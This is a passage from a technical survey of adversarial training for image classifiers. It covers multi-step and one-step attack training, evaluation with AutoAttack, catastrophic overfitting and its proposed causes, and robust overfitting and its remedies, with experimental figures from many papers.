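Xie and Yuille trace the difference to batch normalisation, which most image networks of that period used. During training, it rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. At test time, it uses running averages of those statistics from training. Clean and adversarial images produce noticeably different means and variances, so statistics computed over a mixture describe neither group well.

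To test the explanation, they gave the network separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shared all the other weights. With 30 training steps, accuracy under the long attack rose from 20.9% to 38.3%. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which treats each image on its own, gave 39.0%. This is good evidence that normalisation caused most of the damage. It is less clear why training on a mixture makes the number of attack steps matter so much more, and the idea that clean and adversarial images form two separate "domains" remains a hypothesis. The problem didn't appear with a budget of 8 levels, and other groups had trained robust networks on mixtures for smaller datasets.

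The finding may help explain why Kurakin and colleagues' earlier attempt at multi-step training failed on ImageNet. They used batch normalisation and deliberately mixed clean and adversarial images in the same batch, which they considered important for training at that scale. This mixing may have contributed to the failure, along with the size of the network.

All the accuracies in the table come from an attack that tries to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class. The accuracies would be lower under the usual CIFAR-10 test, where the attack is easier because any wrong class counts as a success.

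### What each step costs

An attack step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training with K attack steps needs roughly K + 1 gradient computations per update. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 110 epochs takes 5.5 million gradient computations, counting each image separately. With 10 attack steps the total is 60.5 million, and with 30 it is 170.5 million.

Measured times follow the rule loosely. *TAET*, a 2025 paper on datasets with very unequal class sizes, reports 54 seconds per epoch with 5 steps, 85 with 10 and 270 with 40. Under the rule, 40 steps should take almost seven times as long as 5, but they took five times as long. More hardware helps only up to a point, because each step needs the alteration from the step before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel (*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*,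 2026).

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoided most of this computation with the "free" method, which replays each batch m times and updates the weights and the alteration together each time. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. The next batch starts with the alteration left over from the last one. They also divided the number of epochs by m, so the total number of weight updates stays the same as in ordinary training.

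The drawback is that the alteration is always slightly out of date, because the weights change between attack steps. PGD runs all its steps against one fixed set of weights.

| CIFAR-10 training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 minutes |
| "Free", m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 minutes |
| "Free", m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 minutes |
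| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 minutes |

With eight repeats, "free" adversarial training appeared to match 7-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. It was less successful on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4 pixel levels. A network trained with four repeats reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack, compared with 36.3% for one trained with two PGD steps, though the PGD training took about three and a half times as long.

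Training also needs fewer steps per epoch if it keeps each example's alteration from the previous epoch. The weights change little between epochs, so an old alteration is still a good starting point. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that one step per epoch, accumulated over ten epochs, reached the same loss on CIFAR-10 as a fresh 12-step attack. Counting only the steps within an epoch would badly understate the strength of that training.

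### Why the number of test steps is not enough

A PGD test can overstate robustness whether it uses 20 steps or 2,000. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, and the level it reaches depends on the step size. They call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of iterations.

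PGD can also fail because of its usual loss, cross-entropy, however many steps it takes. Suppose a network gives three classes raw scores of 10, 7 and 4, which makes the first class about 95% likely. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the probability of the first class then rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The gradient of the loss becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences. In this example the ratio is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores doesn't change it. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests kept 79.67% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, but 41.16% when it used a version of the new loss aimed at particular wrong classes.

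The four attacks in their AutoAttack battery cover for one another's failures:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress slows, and then continues from the best point so far.
- A second Auto-PGD uses the new loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer.
- Square Attack searches at random and uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

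Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. PGD-trained networks lost comparatively little accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%. The "free" network went from 46.19% to 41.47%, so the shortcut had lowered robustness by a few points, which the PGD tests had not detected.

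AutoAttack remains the standard test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls accuracy under attack the main metric in robustness benchmarks. However, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes does worse. This weakens the case for adaptive step sizes but doesn't affect the case for using several different attacks.

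### Diminishing returns

Once training avoids gradient masking, the first few extra steps bring most of the benefit. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied the number of attack steps used in training from 1 to 16. Going from 4 to 8 steps raised robust accuracy by 2.59 percentage points, from 8 to 10 by 0.75, and from 10 to 16 by 0.51. Each additional step added about 0.65 points between 4 and 8 steps, but less than 0.1 between 10 and 16.

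The number of steps after which gains fade varies between settings. In *TAET*, going from 5 to 10 steps raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17%, a far larger gain than Xie and Yuille saw with adversarial images alone. Accuracy under some other attacks kept improving up to 30 steps, but the paper recommends 10 to balance accuracy against training time. Ten is also the usual default in research code, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which used 3 to 5 steps for its own method because its budgets were much smaller.

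Step size matters too, since a few large steps can cover the same distance as many small ones. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with 7 steps of 2 pixel levels and with 2 steps of 8 pixel levels. Under a 100-step attack, their accuracy was 47.2% and 46.2%, respectively.

Extra attack steps at test time also stop reducing accuracy much for a network without masked gradients. *MemLoss* (2025) lengthened a PGD attack on its CIFAR-10 network from 40 steps to 500, and accuracy fell only from 52.23% to 52.10%. By contrast, the logit-pairing network that Xie and Yuille trained with 10 steps lost 44 points when the test attack grew from 10 steps to 2,000.

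A single attack step lands close to where several would have ended only if the gradient's direction changes little between steps. Methods that keep the loss surface smooth can therefore use one step. *SORA* (2026) measures the change by comparing the directions of the first two PGD gradients. In the *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack after 7,027 seconds of training, and three one-step methods came close to or passed 50% in a third to a half of that time.

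## Why can one-step training suddenly lose its robustness?

One-step training can work well for a dozen or more epochs and then fail within a single epoch. The network loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks, while its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, often jumps. Wong and Rice named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss if you track only FGSM and clean accuracy, because both can improve as it happens. Robust overfitting is a different problem, a gradual decline in robustness that also affects multi-step training.

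### A random start helps up to a point

Wong and Rice compared several versions of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They tested each network with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starting points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
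| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With a random start and a step of 10/255, one-step training came within five points of 7-step PGD training in less than a fifth of the time, but the collapse returned with a step of 16/255.

Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start without success, but they used a smaller one, followed by a shorter gradient step. Wong and Rice chose the starting point uniformly from the whole budget and took a full-sized step. In ten runs on MNIST, the Tramèr method averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. The Wong and Rice method averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

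Wong and Rice suggested that the random start helps by adding variety, because plain FGSM almost never changes a pixel by less than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by running a 10-step PGD attack and then rounding each pixel's change to +ε or −ε. These changes varied in size as little as FGSM's, yet training on them gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. The changes therefore don't need to vary in size if the attack finds the right directions.

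They argue that a random start helps because it makes the alterations smaller. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. With a random start, the random move and the gradient step partly cancel for some pixels, which leaves a typical change of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. When they stopped both runs early, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost as high as the 45.60% with a random start.

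This explanation also suggests that a random start will fail once the budget is large enough. On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to only 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Early stopping recovered some robustness at larger budgets, but at 16/255 robust accuracy was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for 10-step PGD training.

### Loss of local linearity

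Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear within the budget by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Their FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

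Catastrophic overfitting can happen even in a shallow network. It occurred in one with a single convolutional layer and four filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across an image. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for catastrophic overfitting.

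Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Here η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets up to 32/255. In a separate test, it did not collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs. Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because GradAlign requires differentiating a gradient.

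*SORA* describes more precisely how the loss becomes nonlinear. After a collapse at a training budget of 8/255, a network's FGSM accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to resist alterations of about the size it trained on but remained vulnerable to smaller ones in the same direction. In one run, gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. This order is consistent with nonlinearity causing the collapse, but the fall in alignment could also be the first stage of a collapse with another cause.

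The training method in *SORA* shortens the attack step when the loss surface becomes more curved. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise, reached 1.90%. So a remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other images.

### A collapse recorded batch by batch

Most training logs record accuracy once per epoch, too rarely to show how the collapse unfolds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and a running average of them that mostly reflects the last few thousand batches.

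Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and a PGD attack's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

The steep fall in robustness took about 75 batches, measured with checkpoints every 25 batches. The training attack had become less reliable before that, and its cosine similarity to the PGD direction had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches. Of the images the network had classified robustly, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. For these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one.

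After the collapse, robust accuracy was as high as 86% when measured with a three-step attack but almost zero when measured with PGD-10. This is gradient masking again, and someone who monitored training with the three-step attack would have seen a large improvement just as the network failed.

Pan then asked whether the training loss could have pulled the weights back. The test moves in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$:

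$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha(w-\bar w)$$

The network has the averaged weights at α = 0 and the current weights at α = 1. Pan recomputed the training attack at every point between them for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. For the later six, moving from the averaged to the current weights removed 69–77% of the robustness to PGD-10. Yet the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end.

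Gradient descent updates the weights using only the slope of the training loss. Suppose a change to the weights raises the training loss from 1.80 to 1.81 and lowers accuracy under PGD-10 from 44% to 11%. Because the loss rose by only 0.01, training barely pushes the weights back, despite the large drop in accuracy. According to Pan, noise from randomly chosen batches can then move the weights farther in that direction.

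These figures may make the training loss look flatter than it is. Pan uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of each label evenly over the ten classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it cannot fall below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of about 2.30. A 7.5% change would then be between an eighth and a fifth of that range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw FGSM accuracy double during the collapse, which suggests that collapsing eventually lowers the training loss. Pan finds that in plain FGSM training the drift has a persistent direction and eventually shifts the average, so random noise is unlikely to be the whole cause.

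### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights stay robust while the current weights fail, training can resume from the average. Pan measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to the average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

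Pan combined this rule with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.45%. The best earlier one-step method in the comparison reached 50.10%, and multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.49%. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

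The timing of a reset matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the averaged weights had also started to fail, and the run ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. A reset at a fixed epoch, which Pan chose knowing when this run would collapse, brought it to 49.99%. Returning to the averaged weights therefore rescues the network, and the accuracy check only determines when to do so.

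The remedy did not fix plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34%, about as good as using the averaged weights without resets. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two harder datasets, the rule never triggered a reset, so Pan's good results there come from the underlying training method. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence, because Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. One other run lost its robustness on test images while accuracy under attack on the held-out images stayed high, and the rule cannot detect that kind of failure.

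### A trigger hidden in the training attack

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some training images, so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They argue that in one-step training, the FGSM alteration becomes the trigger. As in label leaking, the network learns to infer the correct label from the alteration, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy.

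They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 by computing an average FGSM pattern for each class and penalising alterations that resembled it. Without the penalty, random-start FGSM training ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under AutoAttack. With the penalty, accuracy was 44.15% under FGSM and 14.76% under AutoAttack, and the network did not collapse.

Collapsed networks also contained some weights far from the average for their layer. A penalty on these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs, while an ordinary penalty on large weights did not stabilize training. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch restored normal training, but the collapse tended to return.

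One measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits the trigger explanation poorly. A pattern that reveals the class should differ between classes, but the FGSM patterns for different classes, which were distinct in a healthy network at epoch 5, overlapped completely after the collapse. They interpret the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway in the network now dominates the gradients. They suggest that for one of the training methods they studied, the class-specific trigger is only a small part of the alteration.

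Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) provide more evidence that the network exploits easy clues to the class. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, they changed natural images by adding features that help with classification but cannot make a network robust on their own, and this could induce the collapse. Because they changed the data deliberately, this is better evidence about causes than a measurement taken before and after a collapse. It also shows that the training images matter as well as the attack.

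### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that the network forgets features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network tell both from a frog, though not from each other. Wei et al. measure how much a network uses shared features by comparing which internal features contribute to its score for each class and adding up the similarities between classes.

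In one-step training, this total rose until the network was most robust, then fell to 2.1 after robustness collapsed. In a multi-step run at the same budget, it fell from 25.6 at the best epoch to only 9.0 at the end. The drop fits the proposed explanation, but networks trained without adversarial examples also had much lower totals than adversarially trained ones, so a low total may just be another sign that a network is not robust.

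### Which explanation fits best

The explanations overlap, since a network that has learned to detect a trigger could also have a sharply curved loss and weights that have drifted. But they suggest different ways to prevent or undo a collapse, and researchers have partly tested these methods.

| Proposed cause | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of local linearity | Penalise gradients that change direction | No collapse up to 32/255 for Andriushchenko and Flammarion; collapse in all three runs at 16/255 for Zhao and colleagues |
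| Weight drift | Reset the weights to their average | Rescued the modified method from Pan, but not plain FGSM training |
| Trigger in the attack | Penalise patterns typical of a class | No collapse at 16/255 for Zhao and colleagues |
| Forgotten shared features | Preserve the shared features | Wei and colleagues measured the features during the collapse but report no such test |

Loss of local linearity has the broadest support as the immediate cause. Several groups measured it, it appears before accuracy falls, and reducing it usually prevents the collapse. It does not explain why training makes the loss function so curved. The conflicting GradAlign results at 16/255 also suggest that the remedy's success depends on details of the training setup.

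Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images temporarily restored robustness, which gives some reason to prefer the trigger explanation to weight drift. If the network relies on a trigger, training without it should weaken that reliance. Pan's weight-drift account gives no reason to expect a recovery, because clean accuracy improves during the collapse, so training on clean images should not push the weights back.

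Another result from Pan shows that the damage was spread through the network, which counts against a small, separate trigger pathway. Restoring the 20% of weight groups that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. However, Pan used plain FGSM at 8/255, while Zhao and colleagues used random starts at 16/255, so the two studies may not have examined exactly the same failure.

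### Larger budgets and pretrained networks

A larger budget or a longer attack step makes the collapse more likely. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) studied a method that reuses each image's alteration from the previous epoch, with a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 or 18/255. Training collapsed when it used only images with large gradients, but not when it used only images with small gradients.

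The budget at which training collapses varies between networks. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took a large network already adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it with plain FGSM for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. When they adjusted all the weights, training was stable at 8/255, and collapse first appeared at 12/255. A smaller network of a different design, trained from scratch on the same images, collapsed at 8/255.

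When Zhao and Bagchi adjusted only the final layer, the network did not collapse even at 32/255. They suggest that fixed features keep the network from reaching the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described. This stability did not make the network robust, however. At 32/255, its best accuracy under PGD-10 was 5.01%, compared with 10.88% after PGD fine-tuning.

ImageNet results are less consistent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version failed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they had found on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the runs with different random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may explain the difference.

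### How longer training can destroy robustness

The collapse can come at different times even in similar experiments. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports one around epoch 13, and *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports one on CIFAR-10 after 19 epochs. The first paper also found it when training with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the network's answer changes. At larger budgets, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw it with two-step PGD and "free" adversarial training.

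Training for more epochs therefore does not reliably make up for a weak training attack. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, the network had about 40% accuracy under PGD just before the collapse and none afterwards, so stopping a few epochs earlier would have produced a much more robust network. But in the experiments by Wong and Rice, stopping early lowered the clean accuracy of plain FGSM training from 85.18% to 71.14%, probably because the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still high when training stopped.

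Wong and Rice decided when to stop training by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy. This check adds little computation, but the attack needs enough steps to be reliable. Pan's three-step attack, for example, gave a misleading accuracy of 86%.

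## How many epochs are enough, and when are there too many?

Multi-step training is much less prone to sudden collapse, but the result still depends on when training stops. A network trained for too few epochs has not yet learned to resist the attack, while one trained for too many often keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked new ones. The best stopping point depends on the optimiser, the learning rate, the perturbation budget and the amount of data, so no fixed number of epochs always avoids both problems.

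### Stopping too soon

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with several optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. These included stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for adversarial training, and Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Each run lasted 100 epochs with ten attack steps per image. Every batch used either an L-infinity attack or an L1 attack, which limits the total change across all pixel values. An image counted as robust only if the network classified it correctly under L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks.

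After 10 to 15 epochs, robust accuracy, read from the training curves, was roughly 40–44% with Muon but only 25–35% with SGD. On the full test set, the best Muon checkpoint reached 39.27% and the best SGD checkpoint 40.37%. Muon was therefore already close to its peak after 10 to 15 epochs, while SGD still had perhaps 5 to 15 points to gain. Stopping both runs at epoch 12 would have made SGD look much less robust, although it eventually did slightly better.

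By epoch 100, robust accuracy had fallen from its peak to 35.07% with SGD and 37.83% with Muon, while clean accuracy had risen in both runs.

### When robust accuracy starts to fall

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this decline robust overfitting. In their main experiment, they trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with 10-step PGD at 8/255, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

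The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

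The ImageNet result is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released, and its robust accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

The decline in robustness does not show up in clean accuracy, which rose slightly in the main CIFAR-10 run, from 86.1% at the most robust epoch to 86.6% at the end. This is another reason to choose the stopping point by accuracy under attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014.

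A training schedule that works for a small perturbation budget may be too long for a larger one. Wei and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and found that robust overfitting was severe at 8/255 but only slight at 2/255.

### Early stopping against more elaborate methods

Robust overfitting also distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, and researchers regarded this as a substantial improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that the result depended on stopping soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When they ran TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same 20-step test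 attack.

That comparison used the test images to choose the best epoch, which could inflate the result. So Rice and colleagues repeated the procedure on a smaller network, using 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of the best checkpoint in the run.

They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on this smaller network, but none beat early stopping when used alone. Cutout, which hides part of each training image, gave 51.2% robust accuracy at the end of training. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%, and penalties on large weights did worse.

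A shorter schedule can serve the same purpose. In a separate experiment with random-start FGSM, Rice and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually and then lowered it to zero over 50 epochs, which gave a final network with 46.8% robust accuracy. A 200-epoch run with sudden drops in the learning rate reached 46.3% at its best epoch but ended at 40.2%, even though catastrophic overfitting did not occur. They had to choose the length of the shorter schedule carefully, because the final network was less robust with fewer epochs and robust overfitting returned with more.

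### Too few examples

One explanation for robust overfitting is that learning to resist attacks takes more data than learning to classify clean images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that a CIFAR-10 network classified its training images almost perfectly under attack but had only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so the attacks caused most of its errors.

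They then proved that such a gap can arise in a very simple setting. Their model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d numbers, made by multiplying a fixed pattern by the label and adding random noise to every number. They set the noise low enough that a classifier can learn from one example and still get at least 99% of clean inputs right. To resist changes of up to ε in every number, however, the required number of examples n satisfies

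$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. This holds once ε is above a small threshold and as long as it stays below an upper limit. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling ε quadruples the number of examples needed, and quadrupling the length of the input doubles it. Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack.

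For example, suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, the pattern is +1 everywhere, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 6. The classifier multiplies one training example by its label and uses the result as its weights. New inputs then score about 10,000 on average in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier gets fewer than 1% of them wrong.

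Most of the weights' size comes from noise, and an attacker can exploit every weight. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the correct score by about 12,000, enough to make the classifier wrong on most inputs. If the classifier averages 36 examples instead of one, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of six. The same attack then lowers the score by about 2,900, and the classifier withstands it almost every time.

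In this model, more epochs cannot replace more examples. Repeating one example 36 times would not help, because its noise would be the same each time.

The result also fits Wei and colleagues' finding of much more overfitting at a budget of 8/255 than at 2/255. In the range where the formula applies, that increase in budget would multiply the data requirement by about sixteen. But photographs are far more complicated than this model, and the theorem doesn't give the number of images that CIFAR-10 would need. It explains why robustness on new images may stay low, but not why it would fall after reaching a peak. A fall would require the network to learn something harmful in the later epochs.

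### Memorised noise and lost features

Noisy labels are one candidate. A network that keeps reducing its training loss may eventually memorise labels that are wrong or ambiguous. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a simple version of this for models trained with squared error:

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+K\rho\big)^2$$

The gap is the difference between the robust loss on new data and on training data. R is the loss on clean training data, and ρ is the size of the perturbation. K is the upper limit on how fast the model's output can change with its input. The noise level σ² is the lowest loss any model can achieve on new data, because part of the label is unpredictable.

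If σ² is 0.25, R is 0.04 and Kρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16. A model with a training loss of 0.04 has fitted noise that will not recur in new data. Like the result of Schmidt and colleagues, this proves that a gap exists, but it does not prove that test accuracy must decline as training continues.

The attack itself may also make labels wrong. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes within 8/255 can make a CIFAR-10 image look like a different class, even to people. They mainly studied attacks at test time, but preliminary results suggested that attacks during training can do this too. If so, adversarial training would sometimes teach a network to apply the label "horse" to an image that now looks like a deer. Larger budgets should produce more such images, which would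 fit the results of Wei and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues favour the loss of shared features, such as wheels, as the explanation, and they also use it to explain catastrophic overfitting. A wheel in a picture of a car also raises the score for "truck". This accounts for little of the training loss early on, but for a noticeable part once the loss is low. The network can then lower the loss further by relying on features found only in cars, which leaves it with less evidence when an attack disrupts those features. The use of shared features declined after the most robust epoch, which in their main run was epoch 108 of 200.

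This explanation suggests a remedy. The trainer can label a photograph with the probabilities from another trained network, which might include some for "truck", instead of labelling it 100% "car". Wei and colleagues cite a result in which such soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. In their own soft-label run, the use of shared features hardly changed between the best and last epochs. This supports the explanation better than the decline alone does, but soft labels also make wrong labels harder to memorise, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

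Too little data could contribute to both problems, because a network can more easily memorise a small set of images or find shortcuts that work only on those images.

### Averaging, flatter solutions and larger networks

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also points to sharp loss landscapes, in which small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. Averaging the weights over many updates tends to lead to flatter regions and, like early stopping, partly reduces robust overfitting.

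Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions directly by testing a small change to the weights before each update. When Yan and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy with SAM was 46.08% at the best checkpoint and 46.20% at the last. With SGD it fell from 44.11% to 37.23%. However, SAM needs an extra gradient computation for every update, and robustness with SAM still fell by about three points when they trained with L2 attacks.

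Rice and colleagues varied the width of their CIFAR-10 networks and found that wider networks generally had better robust accuracy at their best epoch. Robust overfitting occurred at every width, so even the wider networks needed to stop training near that epoch.

### Longer training with new images

Extra data raised peak robust accuracy more than any other remedy Rice and colleagues tested. They added 500,000 photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training set, and the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, compared with 53.3% without them. In the last epochs robust accuracy averaged 52.9% and fluctuated by several points, so choosing a good checkpoint still mattered.

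Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make up to 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They measured training length by the number of images processed. Five million images equal 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs, and 100 million equal 2,000. In most of the experiments behind their scaling formula, the network trained on each image only once.

Their formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

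N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results, though in the full version B and E depend on the quality of the images. A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. If only the network or only the training set grows, the other term eventually limits progress. Bartoldson and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate when the artificial images are good. Overfitting began sooner with poor images, so quality mattered as well as quantity.

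According to this analysis, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights for longer, on more images, and reached 71.59%.

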